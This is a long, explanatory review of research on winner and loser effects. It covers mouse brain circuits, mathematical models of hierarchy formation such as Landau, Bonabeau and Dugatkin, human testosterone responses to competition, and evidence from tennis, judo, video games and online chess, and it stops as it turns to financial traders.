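In 2025, Mao-Ting Hsu and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) found evidence that the effects of losing depend partly on cells that the effects of winning do not require. This suggests that a loss does not merely undo earlier wins by weakening the synapses they strengthened.

In the experiment described in OIST's *The loser's brain*, researchers ranked male mice within their home cages by tube test. They then matched dominant mice against dominant mice from other cages, and subordinates against subordinates. When the mice went home, the dominant mice that had lost fell in the ranking, and they often lost to cage-mates they used to beat, as AsianScientist's *Why Your Brain Feels Losses More Deeply Than Wins* (2026) notes. Subordinates that had won moved up. Cage-mates never faced each other in the outside contests, so they could not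 have been giving way to a mouse because it had beaten them there.

The researchers then repeated the experiment after destroying the cholinergic interneurons in the dorsomedial striatum. These cells release the messenger acetylcholine and help an animal change its behaviour when circumstances change. Without them, subordinates still rose in rank after a win, as untreated mice did, but dominant mice held on to their rank better after a loss. The paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Social Brain* reprints, reports only that the loser effect was reduced, although some news accounts say it vanished.

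The treated mice could still lose a contest. Hsu's doctoral thesis, *Cholinergic Interneurons of the Dorsomedial Striatum Mediate Winner-Loser Effects on Social Hierarchy*, reports that they formed new hierarchies normally with mice from other cages but were less affected by defeat after returning to their home cages. Such an animal would keep what it gained from winning and lose less after a defeat, so its dominance would be more likely to build up over repeated contests. Nobody has yet tested this by following such mice through a long series of wins and losses.

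One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers looked for the loser effect in dominant mice and the winner effect in subordinate ones. The interneurons might therefore matter in dominant animals but not in subordinate ones, whether they win or lose. Testing dominant winners would be hard because they cannot rise any further in rank.

Repeated defeat also changes the ventral hippocampus, a region with connections to the prefrontal cortex. In *Historical loss weakens competitive behavior by remodeling ventral hippocampal dynamics* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), mice repeatedly lost to mice from a genetically altered strain that is unusually dominant. Each loser then competed with an unfamiliar mouse for a single food pellet when both were hungry. There were 11 mice in each group. The losers held the pellet for less time. They tried to snatch it about as often as their rivals did,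 but their attempts were shorter and they retreated more often.

Excitatory synapses in the losers' ventral hippocampus were weaker than normal. The researchers traced part of the change to Grina, a protein associated with the receptors at these synapses. Restoring its production in the hippocampus gradually brought back the mice's competitiveness, so repairing these synapses can reverse a loser effect, at least in this kind of contest. The comparison mice had walked through a tube alone each day rather than winning contests, so the experiment can't show whether victory strengthens the same synapses.

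Other studies have found more places in the brain where defeat acts. The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice* describes mice that lacked certain receptors for the hormone oxytocin and did not learn to avoid an animal that had beaten them. A drug that blocks the receptors had the same effect when given during the defeat, but not when given afterwards. The mice therefore needed oxytocin to learn from the defeat but not to remember it. The article also reports that some cells in the VMHvl, the attack region, restrain aggression. In zebrafish, a pathway from the habenula, a small structure near the thalamus, influences whether a fish fights on or surrenders. Matsumata, Hirao and colleagues (2025) found in *The habenula-interpeduncular nucleus-median raphe pathway regulates the outcome of social dominance conflicts* that it also affects contests between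 mice.

Winning and losing are only partly separate in the brain, however. Zhou and colleagues could move a mouse up or down in rank by strengthening or weakening the same thalamic synapses, and Nelson and colleagues found that the circuit they studied was strengthened in high-ranking males and weakened in low-ranking ones. Most likely, some synapses respond to both wins and losses, while defeat also engages cells that winning does not. Lin's laboratory is comparing the two more directly. According to the US National Institutes of Health grant record *The Neural Mechanisms of Winner and Loser Effect* (2024), the team is recording from 13 brain regions as mice repeatedly win or lose, in a project that runs until June 2027.

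Defeat may affect dominant animals more than subordinate ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice*, review experiments in which dominant mice avoided others after repeated defeats while subordinates remained largely unaffected. Losing would then do more to restrain the animals that most need restraint. But high-ranking mice may also be more vulnerable to stress unrelated to social contests, in which case loss of status would not fully explain their avoidance.

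### Pushing is not attacking

The two main lines of research measure different things. In the home-cage test, researchers count attacks, whereas a mouse can win the tube test by refusing to move. Zheng and colleagues mention rats that won in the tube because they froze after a dose of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. Nelson and colleagues used both tests on the same mice and found that how much a mouse attacked did not predict its later rank in the tube. High-ranking males differed in being less defensive. Destroying the mediodorsal thalamus disrupted the tube rankings but did not change aggression. Earlier work, however, had found that among mice that live together, higher-ranking males are also more aggressive.

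The thalamic pathway is mainly involved in persisting in contests, and the amygdala pathway is mainly involved in starting and prolonging attacks. The drive to start contests and the drive to persist in them may therefore rise separately, so a rise in one is not evidence of a rise in the other.

The home-cage experiments also test only half of the feedback loop. They show that victory makes a mouse more aggressive, but not that aggression helps it win, because Lin's team chose docile intruders so that the residents would keep winning. A mouse that attacks sooner and for longer might do no better against an equal, and could do worse if it picked fights it should have avoided. The tube experiments test the second half more directly, since the mice in them went on to beat cage-mates that had been pushing them out.

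Nearly all of this work used male mice, and the results may not hold for females. When Lin's laboratory raised or lowered dopamine in females, their aggression did not change. In people, Nelson and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which activity in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex varied with a person's own status or an opponent's. Those studies recorded how the brain responds to rank, not how repeated victories change it. Hsu says there is little evidence about which human circuits produce this kind of flexible social behaviour, and points out that someone who is the boss at home may rank last at work.

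## How winner and loser effects produce hierarchies in mathematical models

In 1922 the zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe reported that between any two hens in a flock, one has the right to peck the other. These relations usually come close to what biologists call a linear hierarchy, in which the top hen pecks all the others, the second pecks all but the first, and so on down to a hen that pecks nobody. Landau (1951), in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies*, calculated that differences in strength, the obvious explanation, were unlikely to produce such an orderly result.

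Landau first needed a measure of order. He counted how many flock-mates each hen dominates, and called this number *v*. In a flock of *n* hens, his hierarchy index is

*h* = 12/(*n*³ − *n*) × the sum of (*v* − (*n* − 1)/2)² over all the hens.

The index is 0 if every hen dominates the same number of others and 1 if each hen dominates all those ranked below her. In a typical flock of ten, the hens dominated 8, 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, which gives an index of 0.975.

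If all hens were equally strong and chance decided each relation, the index would average 3/(*n* + 1), or 0.27 for ten hens. Landau used 200 staged fights between hens to estimate how much real differences would add. Comb size predicted victory best, with a correlation of 0.593. A trait with that much influence would give an index of about 0.34 in a large flock and, by the same formula, about 0.52 in a flock of ten. Several traits combined might predict fights better than comb size alone, so differences in strength may raise the index further. But they could produce a near-perfect ladder only if very small differences almost always decided who dominated whom.

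In a second paper the same year, Landau let existing rank affect later contests. If a hen's chance of winning rose in proportion to the number of flock-mates she already dominated, the flock moved only slightly towards a linear hierarchy, and a large flock hardly moved at all. But if no hen challenged a flock-mate that dominated at least two more birds than she did, a linear hierarchy was the only stable arrangement. In that case, the hierarchy depends on low-ranking hens holding back, and the top hen need not become more aggressive.

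### The Bonabeau model

In 1995, Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg showed how a hierarchy could form among animals that start out identical. In their model, which *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) summarises, animals wander at random over a grid. When one steps onto an occupied square, it fights the occupant and the winner gets the square. The animals fight more often when the grid is more crowded.

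Each animal has a dominance score, *F*, which starts at zero. When animal *i* fights animal *j*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ))).

An animal's probability of winning is a logistic function of the difference between its score and its opponent's. It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the animal's lead grows. The slope, *k*, sets how strongly a given lead affects the probability. After the fight, the winner's score rises by a fixed amount and the loser's falls by the same amount. Between fights, all scores fade towards zero.

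Suppose two equal animals fight repeatedly, with a step of 1, a slope of 0.5 and no fading. Each has a 50% chance of winning the first fight. Afterwards the winner's score is 1 and the loser's is −1, and this lead of 2 gives the winner a 73% chance of winning the second fight. If it wins again, its chance rises to 88% in the third fight, and if it wins that too, to 95% in the fourth. The winner of the first fight therefore has about a 61% chance of winning the next three, so one lucky win will probably make it dominant even though it was never the stronger animal.

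Each win in this sequence raises the animal's chance of winning by less than the one before, because that chance can't exceed 100%. The animal's score still rises by a full point each time. If the score represents dominance drive, the drive keeps growing long after it has stopped affecting who wins.

### The threshold between equality and hierarchy

This outcome changes when scores fade over time. *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation* (Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada, 2020) uses a version of the model in which a score loses a constant proportion of its value per unit of time. The memory time, *T*, is how long an animal that stops fighting takes to lose about 63% of its score.

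Whether a small lead grows or shrinks depends on how often the animals fight. Suppose the two animals above have scores of 0.1 and −0.1. The leader wins 52.5% of fights, so each fight adds an average of 0.05 to its score. Fading lowers its score at a rate of 0.1 per memory time, so two fights per memory time keep the lead steady. The lead grows if they fight more often than that, and they drift back to equality if they fight less often.

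For a group of *N* animals, Miyaguchi and colleagues show that equality becomes unstable when

fights per animal per unit of time × step > 2(*N* − 1) / (*N* × *k* × *T*).

With two animals and the values above, this gives the same threshold of two fights per memory time. In a large group the threshold is nearly four, because a leader's typical opponent has an average score rather than a very low one.

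Above the threshold, the lead grows until it fades as fast as fights add to it. The table shows where the two animals' average scores settle.

| Fights per memory time | Leader's final score | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 10 | 10.0 | over 99.9% |

With steps this large, chance would make the real scores fluctuate around these averages, and just above the threshold the two animals might swap places. The leader's score would still tend to settle around a fixed level. A small increase in the number of fights can turn equality into a clear hierarchy, but even an animal that won every fight would average no more than one point for each fight in a memory time.

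The threshold depends on memory time. The winner effect in crickets fades within minutes, so they would have to fight far more often than mice for their wins to build up.

### How the rule for forgetting changes the result

Miyaguchi and colleagues also describe Bonabeau's original model, in which scores faded by a different rule. Small scores faded in proportion to their size, but the loss levelled off for large ones, so an animal with a score of 100 lost no more per hour than one with a score of 10. If an animal won often enough to gain more per hour than this maximum loss, its score would rise forever.

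This probably explains the problem with the original simulations. According to *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, Sousa and Stauffer found that their sharp threshold was an artifact of scores that never settled. The threshold vanished when they changed the rule so that scores settled, and it returned after a further change made a given lead matter more as the group became more unequal.

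Researchers have since disagreed about which versions of the model have a true threshold. Lacasa and Luque's *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited* used equations for the average scores to confirm a threshold in Bonabeau's model, but found none in Stauffer's later version. In Stauffer's version, frequent enough fighting makes a hierarchy possible, but a group that starts out equal can also stay equal. Malarz's *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph* notes that whether a threshold appears depends on how the animals forget. A hierarchy can last only if fights renew it faster than the animals forget it, but we shouldn't expect a real group to switch from equality to hierarchy at one precise frequency of fighting.

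Chance also affects the shape of the hierarchy. When Miyaguchi and colleagues simulated 32 identical animals at 1.3 times the threshold, the group could settle with 8 or 12 animals in an upper class, depending on small differences in starting scores.

### Winner effects alone and loser effects alone

In Bonabeau's model, an animal gains as much from a win as it loses from a defeat. Lee Dugatkin separated the two effects in a 1997 model. *Data-Based Analysis of Winner-Loser Models of Hierarchy Formation in Animals* (Lindquist and Chase, 2009) describes Dugatkin's model in detail. Each animal has an estimate of its own fighting power. A win multiplies this estimate by a fixed factor, such as 1.1, and a loss reduces it by a fixed percentage. An animal fights only if its estimate is above a certain level. If one animal refuses, the other wins by default, and if both refuse, nothing changes.

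With winner effects alone, no animal's estimate of its own fighting ability ever falls, so they all keep fighting. Dugatkin found that the group formed a linear hierarchy in which every animal had a clear rank. With loser effects alone, one animal clearly ranked first, but the others had lost too often to be willing to fight one another, so their ranks stayed unclear.

The two hierarchies have similar leaders but different causes. With winner effects alone, the leader's estimate rises with each win and never falls. If each win raises it by 10%, 50 wins multiply it by about 117. With loser effects alone, the leader's estimate never rises above its starting value, and it dominates the group because the others have given up. Seeing one animal dominate the rest is therefore not enough to conclude that winning made it more domineering.

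Bekoff (2000) reported that data on coyotes closely matched a modified version of Dugatkin's model. This is encouraging, but adapting a model to a species before the comparison makes a close match easier to get.

### Whether hierarchies drift towards a single ruler

In the models so far, the amount of dominance individuals gain or lose in a fight doesn't depend on their opponent's rank. In real groups, an upset victory over a leader usually raises the winner's status more than an ordinary win does. Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, therefore let the winner of each fight take a fixed fraction of the loser's status. The total amount of status stays constant, and individuals' status doesn't fade over time.

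If one animal has status *S*₁ and its opponent has a lower status, *S*₂, the higher-ranking animal wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*S*₂/*S*₁)^α).

The exponent α sets how much higher status improves an animal's chance of winning. When α is 0, both animals are equally likely to win. When α is 1, an animal with twice its opponent's status wins two fights in three.

When high status gave no advantage, or was a handicap, the distribution of status became stable. It could still be very unequal, so great inequality doesn't prove that there is a winner effect. For example, if losers gave up 81% of their status each time, most individuals had very little and a few had a great deal, even though both opponents were equally likely to win every fight.

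When high status gave any advantage, the group moved towards a state in which one individual held nearly all the status. This happened quickly if the advantage was large, but with a small advantage the change could be so slow that the group appeared stable for a long time.

Hickey and Davidsen compared their simulations with records of fights among 26 female mountain goats over four summers. The goats' ranks barely changed from year to year, and the model reproduced this if a loser gave up about 1% of her status in each fight. At that rate, the drift towards a single ruler would take about 59 years, but mountain goats live only 12 to 15, so deaths and the arrival of young adults would keep interrupting it. But the match is not strong evidence for the model, because older goats almost always beat younger ones, so age alone would also keep the order stable.

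### When the group creates the feedback

A winner may also rise without changing internally, because others treat it differently. Kawakatsu, Chodrow and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of hierarchy in networked endorsement dynamics*, modelled this with a group whose members endorse one another and prefer to endorse those who already have high standing. Older endorsements gradually count for less. An endorsement can mean expressing friendship, hiring a university's graduate or losing a fight, which counts as endorsing the winner.

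If the preference for high standing is weak, random choices keep everyone roughly equal. Above a critical strength, one or more members collect most of the endorsements, and if the preference is strong enough, only one does. In some versions, equality and hierarchy are both stable over a range of strengths, so which one a group has depends on its history. A second preference, for endorsing members close to one's own standing, makes the hierarchy steadier and slightly less unequal but doesn't change the critical strength.

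Unlike most such models, this one can be fitted to records of real groups. Kawakatsu and colleagues fitted it to data on two groups of parakeets, a fraternity of 17 students, and the hiring of mathematicians among 70 universities. For the parakeets and students, the best-fitting version gave more weight to endorsements from members of high standing. In that version, equality breaks down when the preference exceeds a critical value of about 2. The estimated preferences were 3.03 and 2.86 for the parakeets and 2.33 for the students. For the mathematicians, a version based on the number of endorsements fitted best, and the estimate of 1.28 was slightly below the critical value of 1.36. At that level equality would not break down, but an existing hierarchy could survive.

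Past endorsements also lost half their direct weight quickly, in about five years for the universities, two weeks for the students and one or two weeks for the parakeets. The parakeet figures are rough because the observations covered only four weeks.

These results suggest that such groups could sustain a hierarchy through endorsements alone, but they don't show that endorsements created it. All group members are alike in the model, so if some parakeets were stronger than others, their repeated wins would look like the effect of high standing. Still, the model shows that a winner can keep rising without any increase in its dominance drive. Smith and Dukas suggest that something similar happens when parents and employers give winners more resources.

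### Which assumptions produce a runaway

Whether dominance escalates in these models depends mainly on what offsets the gain from each win. It can escalate without limit if every win adds to the score and nothing removes more from a high score than from a low one. This can happen in Dugatkin's model when there are winner effects but no loser effects, and in Bonabeau's original model when fights are frequent. If high scores fade faster than low ones, as in the version that Miyaguchi and colleagues use, the score levels off. Hickey and Davidsen's model leads to the greatest possible inequality because status never fades and those who have it can win more of it more easily. Even then, the ruler's status cannot exceed the group's total.

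A runaway is also impossible if animals fight only to find out which of them is stronger. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2018) models two animals whose difference in fighting ability is fixed. Each learns about that difference from the results of their fights. Once the weaker animal has learned enough, it gives up the food or other resource without a fight. Fighting is therefore common when the animals first meet and then declines. Meeting more often can reduce aggression, because the animals learn sooner.

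In this model, an animal uses its wins to correct its belief about its strength, and the belief stops changing once it is accurate. In Bonabeau's model, a win makes the next win more likely regardless of the animal's strength, so the animal's score has no correct value to approach.

### Testing the models on real groups

All these rules can produce an orderly hierarchy, so observing such a hierarchy is weak evidence for any of them. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) argues that researchers should instead watch how hierarchies form. It describes experiments in which Chase and colleagues let cichlid fish establish dominance, separated them for two weeks so that they forgot one another, and then put them back together.

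When two fish met twice on their own, the same one dominated both times in 94% of pairs, which suggests that lasting differences between the fish decided the outcome. But when four fish met twice as a group, the same fish dominated both times in only 75% of pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different order the second time. As Landau had argued, differences in strength therefore could not fully explain the hierarchies.

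Winner and loser effects did not account for the gap. This species showed no winner effect. Fish that had lost before lost again 87% of the time in isolated pairs, but only 59% of the time in groups of four, which did not differ significantly from chance. The experiment might have missed a modest loser effect in groups. Still, the result is a serious problem for models that apply effects measured in isolated pairs unchanged to groups. It comes from one species, and few researchers have repeated the test in others.

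Lindquist and Chase tested the equations on 14 groups of four hens. Observers had recorded all 7,257 pecks and other physical attacks over two days, from the moment the hens met. A hen's chance of winning an encounter rose with her record of past wins, roughly along the S-shaped curve in Bonabeau's model. But it levelled off at about 90%, so even a hen with a very large lead lost about one encounter in ten. In a simulation of one group with Bonabeau's model, the ranks were fixed by the fifth encounter, while the real hens took much longer to settle theirs.

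The hens also behaved in ways that none of the models predicted. They attacked in bursts, where one hen pecked another many times in a row and the victim rarely hit back. Only 1.9% of attacks reversed the direction of the previous attack between the same two hens. Lindquist and Chase think that hens recognise one another and pay attention to other hens' fights, whereas the models give each animal no information about its opponents except a score. To test the models, they had to count each peck as a separate win, which may be unfair to the models if a burst is a single contest.

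Chase and Lindquist propose a model without scores, in which every pair of animals fights and the group tends to correct circular relations, where A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. Their simulations reproduced how the hens' hierarchies formed, including brief periods when the ranking was not perfectly linear. A hierarchy can form this way without a rise in any animal's dominance drive.

A newer model of fighting in mice still includes an effect of past wins. *Network Hawkes Process Models for Exploring Latent Hierarchy in Social Animal Interactions* (Ward, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the exact time of each fight, and each win over an opponent temporarily raises the rate at which the winner attacks that opponent again. The final version, which also allows for bursts and reversals, described the data better than existing methods. However, the feedback operates within each pair of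 mice, and a winner effect in the strict sense would have to carry over to new opponents.

Evidence from wild animals mostly concerns hierarchies that have already formed. *To grunt or not to grunt*, a study of calls among wild female olive baboons, ranked the females with a system like chess ratings, in which the loser of each contest gives points to the winner. In both groups, the number of points per contest that best matched three to four years of threats, chases and attacks was about zero. Scores that hardly changed still correctly predicted 92% of outcomes in one group and 82% in the other.

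Winning did not make these baboons steadily more dominant over those years. But we can infer little from this about how they reached their ranks, because the mechanisms that form a hierarchy differ from those that maintain it, according to *The centennial of the pecking order*. The scores would have stayed the same whether a feedback loop had already levelled off or past wins had never affected the hierarchy.

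## Winning, testosterone and later performance in people

In the models, a small lead grows only if each contest affects the next strongly enough before the effect fades. Researchers looking for such a loop in people mostly start from Mazur's biosocial model, which drew on studies of male rhesus monkeys whose testosterone rose after victories and fell after defeats. For the loop to work in people, winning must raise testosterone, the extra testosterone must make the winner more aggressive or competitive, and winners must become more likely to win again. Any of these steps could happen without the others. A win might raise testosterone that then has no effect on behaviour, or improve later performance through confidence alone.

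### Testosterone after a win

In 1980 Mazur and Lamb reported that testosterone rose in male tennis players after a decisive win compared with a loss. Exercise also raises testosterone, so the difference may have come from how hard the winners and losers exerted themselves. To avoid this problem, Gladue and colleagues (1989) randomly assigned men to win or lose a reaction-time contest, and the winners again had higher testosterone.

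*Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) pooled 60 comparisons of winners and losers, with more than 2,500 participants. On average, winners' testosterone rose by 0.20 standard deviations more than losers' did (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). This effect was 0.23 in men and 0.14 in women. Only the men's figure was statistically significant, but the difference between the sexes was not, and a correction for missing studies raised the women's figure to 0.22. In percentage terms, testosterone rose by about 8% in winners and hardly changed in losers.

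About 65% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. One of these differences was the setting:

| | In the laboratory | Outside it, mostly in sport |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Women | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The 0.61 figure comes from only five samples of women and was not statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 comparisons, by John Archer in 2006, found the opposite pattern, with a larger effect in the laboratory (0.38) than in sport (0.05).

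The timing of the first testosterone sample mattered more than the setting. The effect was 0.59 in studies that took this sample more than ten minutes before the contest, and 0.09 in those that took it later but still before the contest. Studies outside the laboratory more often sampled early, and when Geniole and colleagues adjusted for timing, the difference between settings was no longer statistically significant.

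Athletes may also respond more strongly because they care more about the result. The gap remained when Geniole and colleagues looked only at contests without physical activity, so exertion does not fully explain it. Selection might explain some of the gap. The average effect was 0.03 when researchers rigged the contest to choose the winners, and 0.35 when the players' skill decided the result, so the best-controlled studies support the claim least. However, nearly all the rigged contests took place in laboratories, so it is hard to tell whether the effect shrank because of the rigging or because nobody cared much about winning.

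Even the direction of the effect varies between individual studies. Testosterone rose in losers but not in winners in two small experiments, *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity* and *Threat perception and familiarity moderate the androgen response to competition in women*. A meta-analysis of football matches, *Steroid hormones and psychological responses to soccer matches*, found a larger response in winners. Geniole and colleagues also found more statistically significant results than such small studies should produce, possibly because some null results were never published. Winning probably does raise testosterone a little in sport, at least in men, but the laboratory evidence is weak.

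### From testosterone to aggression

In *Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour*, Carré, Campbell and colleagues (2013) had 237 students play a boxing or volleyball video game that they controlled by moving their bodies. The researchers decided at random who would win by making the computer opponent either very easy or very hard to beat. Each student then played a second game for money, supposedly against another student. They could press buttons to earn points, protect their points or take points from the other player, who kept stealing from them. The researchers used taking points as their measure of aggression, because students could not keep the points they took and so only hurt the other player.

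Testosterone rose 0.71 standard deviations more in men who won than in men who lost, but winning made almost no difference to women's testosterone. Winning did not make the students significantly more aggressive. The evidence that testosterone links winning to aggression depends on a mediation analysis, which multiplies the effect of winning on testosterone by the association between testosterone and aggression. In men, this product was significantly above zero.

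Random assignment supports only the first half of that calculation. Men whose testosterone rose took more points whether they had won or lost. Something else, such as how agitated they were, might have caused both the rise and the aggression. Carré and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strong causal claims, and note that winners and losers may have differed in physical effort.

Other studies have found a weaker link. Geniole, Bird and colleagues, in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, pooled 31 estimates of how aggression varies with short-term changes in testosterone. The correlation was 0.16 in men, or 0.12 after correcting for unpublished studies, and 0.01 in women. The studies of men averaged 47 participants, but a study would need about 100 to detect the correlation even if its true size matched an optimistic estimate.

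The same meta-analysis covered just over a dozen experiments in which researchers gave people testosterone, which directly tests whether it causes aggression. The effect was a correlation of 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.11. These experiments provide no good evidence that testosterone makes people more aggressive, though they do not rule out a small effect.

An average near zero could also hide effects in some people. In one trial with 306 men, testosterone increased aggression only in those with a form of the androgen-receptor gene that makes the receptor more responsive. In an earlier trial with 114 men, it did so only in those who were already relatively dominant or impulsive. If this is right, testosterone would strengthen the loop most in people who already seek dominance. But testing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, and Geniole and colleagues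 say independent teams need to repeat these results with large samples.

Long courses of testosterone may have a different effect from a single dose. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* is a meta-analysis that found what its title states, and one of its trials gave men weekly injections for up to eight weeks. We can infer little from this about the effect of an 8% rise in testosterone after a win. Men who report feeling more irritable also may not behave more aggressively.

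The largest recent trial tested competitiveness instead of aggression. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 1,000 men a nasal gel containing either testosterone or a placebo. In earlier work, this dose raised testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%, several times the average rise after a win. Half an hour later, the men chose whether to be paid a fixed rate for their work or to compete for payment in a tournament. Those given testosterone chose to compete 1.9 percentage points more often, with a confidence interval from −4.1 to 7.9. The effect was no stronger in men with dominant personalities, and testosterone did not change willingness to take financial risks. The trial counts against the idea that a brief surge makes men much keener to compete, but it does not show what testosterone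 does in women or over longer periods.

By a rough calculation, testosterone could add little to the loop. Geniole and colleagues' figures imply that a male winner's change in testosterone exceeds a male loser's by about a third of the standard deviation of such changes. If the correlation of 0.16 between these changes and aggression were entirely causal, winning rather than losing would raise aggression through testosterone by about a third of 0.16, or 0.05 standard deviations. The effect might be larger for an important match, but on average it would be too small to notice. In California mice, by contrast, injections of testosterone after a fight clearly made males more likely to win later.

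### Close contests in tennis and judo

Winning could still improve people's later performance without testosterone. In tennis, a set that reaches six games each usually goes to a tie-break, a short series of points that decides the set. When two players of similar rank play a close tie-break, the result is nearly a matter of luck, so it is a fair substitute for random assignment. Lionel Page and John Coates (2017) found that among professional men, the winner of a close tie-break was more likely to win the next set, but they did not find this in women.

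The weakness of this method, as Smith and Dukas point out, is that one player may be in better form that day. Suppose that better form gives one of two equally ranked players a 60% chance of winning the tie-break and the same chance in the next set. The winner of the tie-break will then win the next set 52% of the time, even if the tie-break changed nothing. With a 70% chance, the figure is 58%. A small advantage after a tie-break is therefore weak evidence of a winner effect. The players also face the same opponent in the next set, so the advantage may arise because the loser has become discouraged.

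Judo avoids the second problem. A bronze-medal bout can match someone who has just lost a semi-final against someone who has just won in the repechage, a second-chance round for competitors beaten earlier. Danny Cohen-Zada and colleagues (2017) found that men who had won their previous bout were more likely to win the next, but again found no effect in women. Selection is less of a concern than in most sports, because the semi-final loser had got further in the main draw and was probably no weaker. But because a recent winner faced a recent loser, we can't tell whether winning helped one or losing hurt the other.

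Results from other sports are mixed. A 2018 study of football teams that scored just before half-time found no such momentum. In college baseball and softball, teams are more likely to win both games of a double-header if they play them on the same day. This may be because the effect of winning fades overnight, or because a team's good form does.

### Winners chosen at random

The effect of winning in Smith and Dukas's Overwatch experiment, where chance rather than form decided who won the first round, was probably larger than their published figure of 0.25 suggests. That figure matches a statistic half the size of the usual measure, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By the usual measure, their results imply a gap of about half a standard deviation, or roughly four eliminations in the second round.

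Smith and Dukas excluded five assigned losers who had won their first round and one assigned winner who had lost. This removed some strong players from the losing group and a weak one from the winning group, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. But even if each of the six had scored 15 eliminations above or below their group's average, including them would have narrowed the gap by less than one elimination.

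Unlike the studies of tennis and judo, the experiment found no significant difference between men and women. Tennis and judo may affect the sexes differently, or the earlier studies may have missed an effect in women.

### Hundreds of thousands of chess games

Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, looked for winner and loser effects in "bullet" games on Lichess, a free chess website. In these games, each player has one minute for all their moves. One group of 36 fairly strong players, rated 1700 to 1900, had played over 590,000 bullet games, and another group of 25 grandmasters had played more than 220,000. Nearly 89% of the grandmasters' games began within five minutes of the start of the previous one, so even a short-lived effect should have lasted into the next game.

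In their model, a player's chance of winning a game is

1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β*x* + γ₁*c* + γ₂*d*))).

α is the player's ability to beat an equally rated opponent with the black pieces. *c* records whether the player has white, which is an advantage, and *d* is the difference between the two players' ratings. *x* is the player's recent record minus their long-run record. When the researchers looked back one game, a player who usually wins half the time had an *x* of 0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. The coefficient β is the effect of recent results. The model estimates a β for each player and an average for the group, so the researchers can detect both an effect that everyone shares and effects limited to a few people.

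The average β was close to zero in both groups, and in two more groups with ratings in between. Looking back five or ten games made no difference, nor did using longer games of up to six minutes. For individual players, winning the previous game instead of losing it changed the estimated chance of winning the next by between −10 and +12 percentage points, with most estimates near zero. When Gee and colleagues shuffled the order of each player's results, which would destroy any real winner effect, they got similar estimates for the 1700 to 1900 group. The estimates matched less closely for the grandmasters, whose games the model describes less well.

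The model did detect the small advantage of playing white, which raised an even chance of winning to 52% in the lower-rated group and 56% among grandmasters. It would probably also have detected an average winner effect much larger than two percentage points. However, the model uses the same β for wins and losses. If some players improve after a win and others try harder after a loss, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Players also decide when to stop, and those most upset by a defeat may log off before it can affect another game.

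### Why the results differ

A winner effect does not seem to require a physical contest, because the video game experiment also found one. The importance of the result is a more plausible explanation for the chess findings than the lack of physical contact. An Olympic hopeful competing for a medal has much more at stake than someone playing one of dozens of bullet games in an evening. Testosterone responses are also larger in sport. But the video game experiment found an effect even though the students playing Overwatch had little at stake beyond a small cash prize.

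Experience may explain more. Under the self-assessment hypothesis, a win matters because the winner learns something new about their ability. A student who beats a stranger by 20 eliminations in an unfamiliar setting learns a good deal. The lower-rated chess players had played an average of over 16,000 bullet games and knew from their ratings how good they were, so they learned almost nothing from one more win. If this is right, the winner effect should be strongest in beginners and fade with practice. Researchers could test this with the first few games of new Lichess accounts.

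Matchmaking could also hide a lasting winner effect, though not one that acted mainly on the next game. Lichess pairs players with similar ratings and raises a player's rating after a win. If winning made someone better for weeks, their rating would rise, and the model would count the improvement as ordinary skill.

Geniole and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes in how testosterone responds to winning, which weakens testosterone as an explanation for why the studies of tennis and judo found effects only in men.

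### How large a human winner effect could be

The most favourable estimate from a randomised experiment comes from the video game, where assigned winners later outscored assigned losers by about half a standard deviation. With that gap, an assigned winner would outscore an assigned loser about 63% of the time. If winning helped as much as losing hurt, an assigned winner would outscore someone with neither experience about 56% of the time. In animals, Yan and colleagues found that past winners win about two-thirds of their later fights. Among experienced chess players, the average effect is probably no more than a couple of percentage points and may be zero.

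In the Bonabeau model, effects of these sizes would make a lead self-sustaining only if people competed often enough. If the winner of a first contest between two equals had a 63% chance of winning the second, the two would need to compete about four times within one memory time, the time in which most of the effect fades. If winning instead of losing raised a player's chance in the next game by only two percentage points, each member of a large group would need to play about 50 games in that time. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect fades in people, so it is not known whether anyone competes often enough to reach either threshold.

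These studies also measured how well people performed, not how much they wanted to control others. A student who shoots better after a win has not necessarily become more domineering. In Carré and colleagues' experiment, students who won were not significantly more aggressive than those who lost.

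## Winning streaks and risk-taking among financial traders

Unlike a tennis player who has won a set, a trader who has made a profit can raise the stakes for the next round. John Coates, a former trader who also worked on the study of tennis tie-breaks, proposed that a winner effect operates in financial markets. In a passage that Collins quotes in *The winner effect in humans*, Coates compares traders in the technology boom of the 1990s to animals whose high testosterone makes them wander into the open, oblivious to danger.

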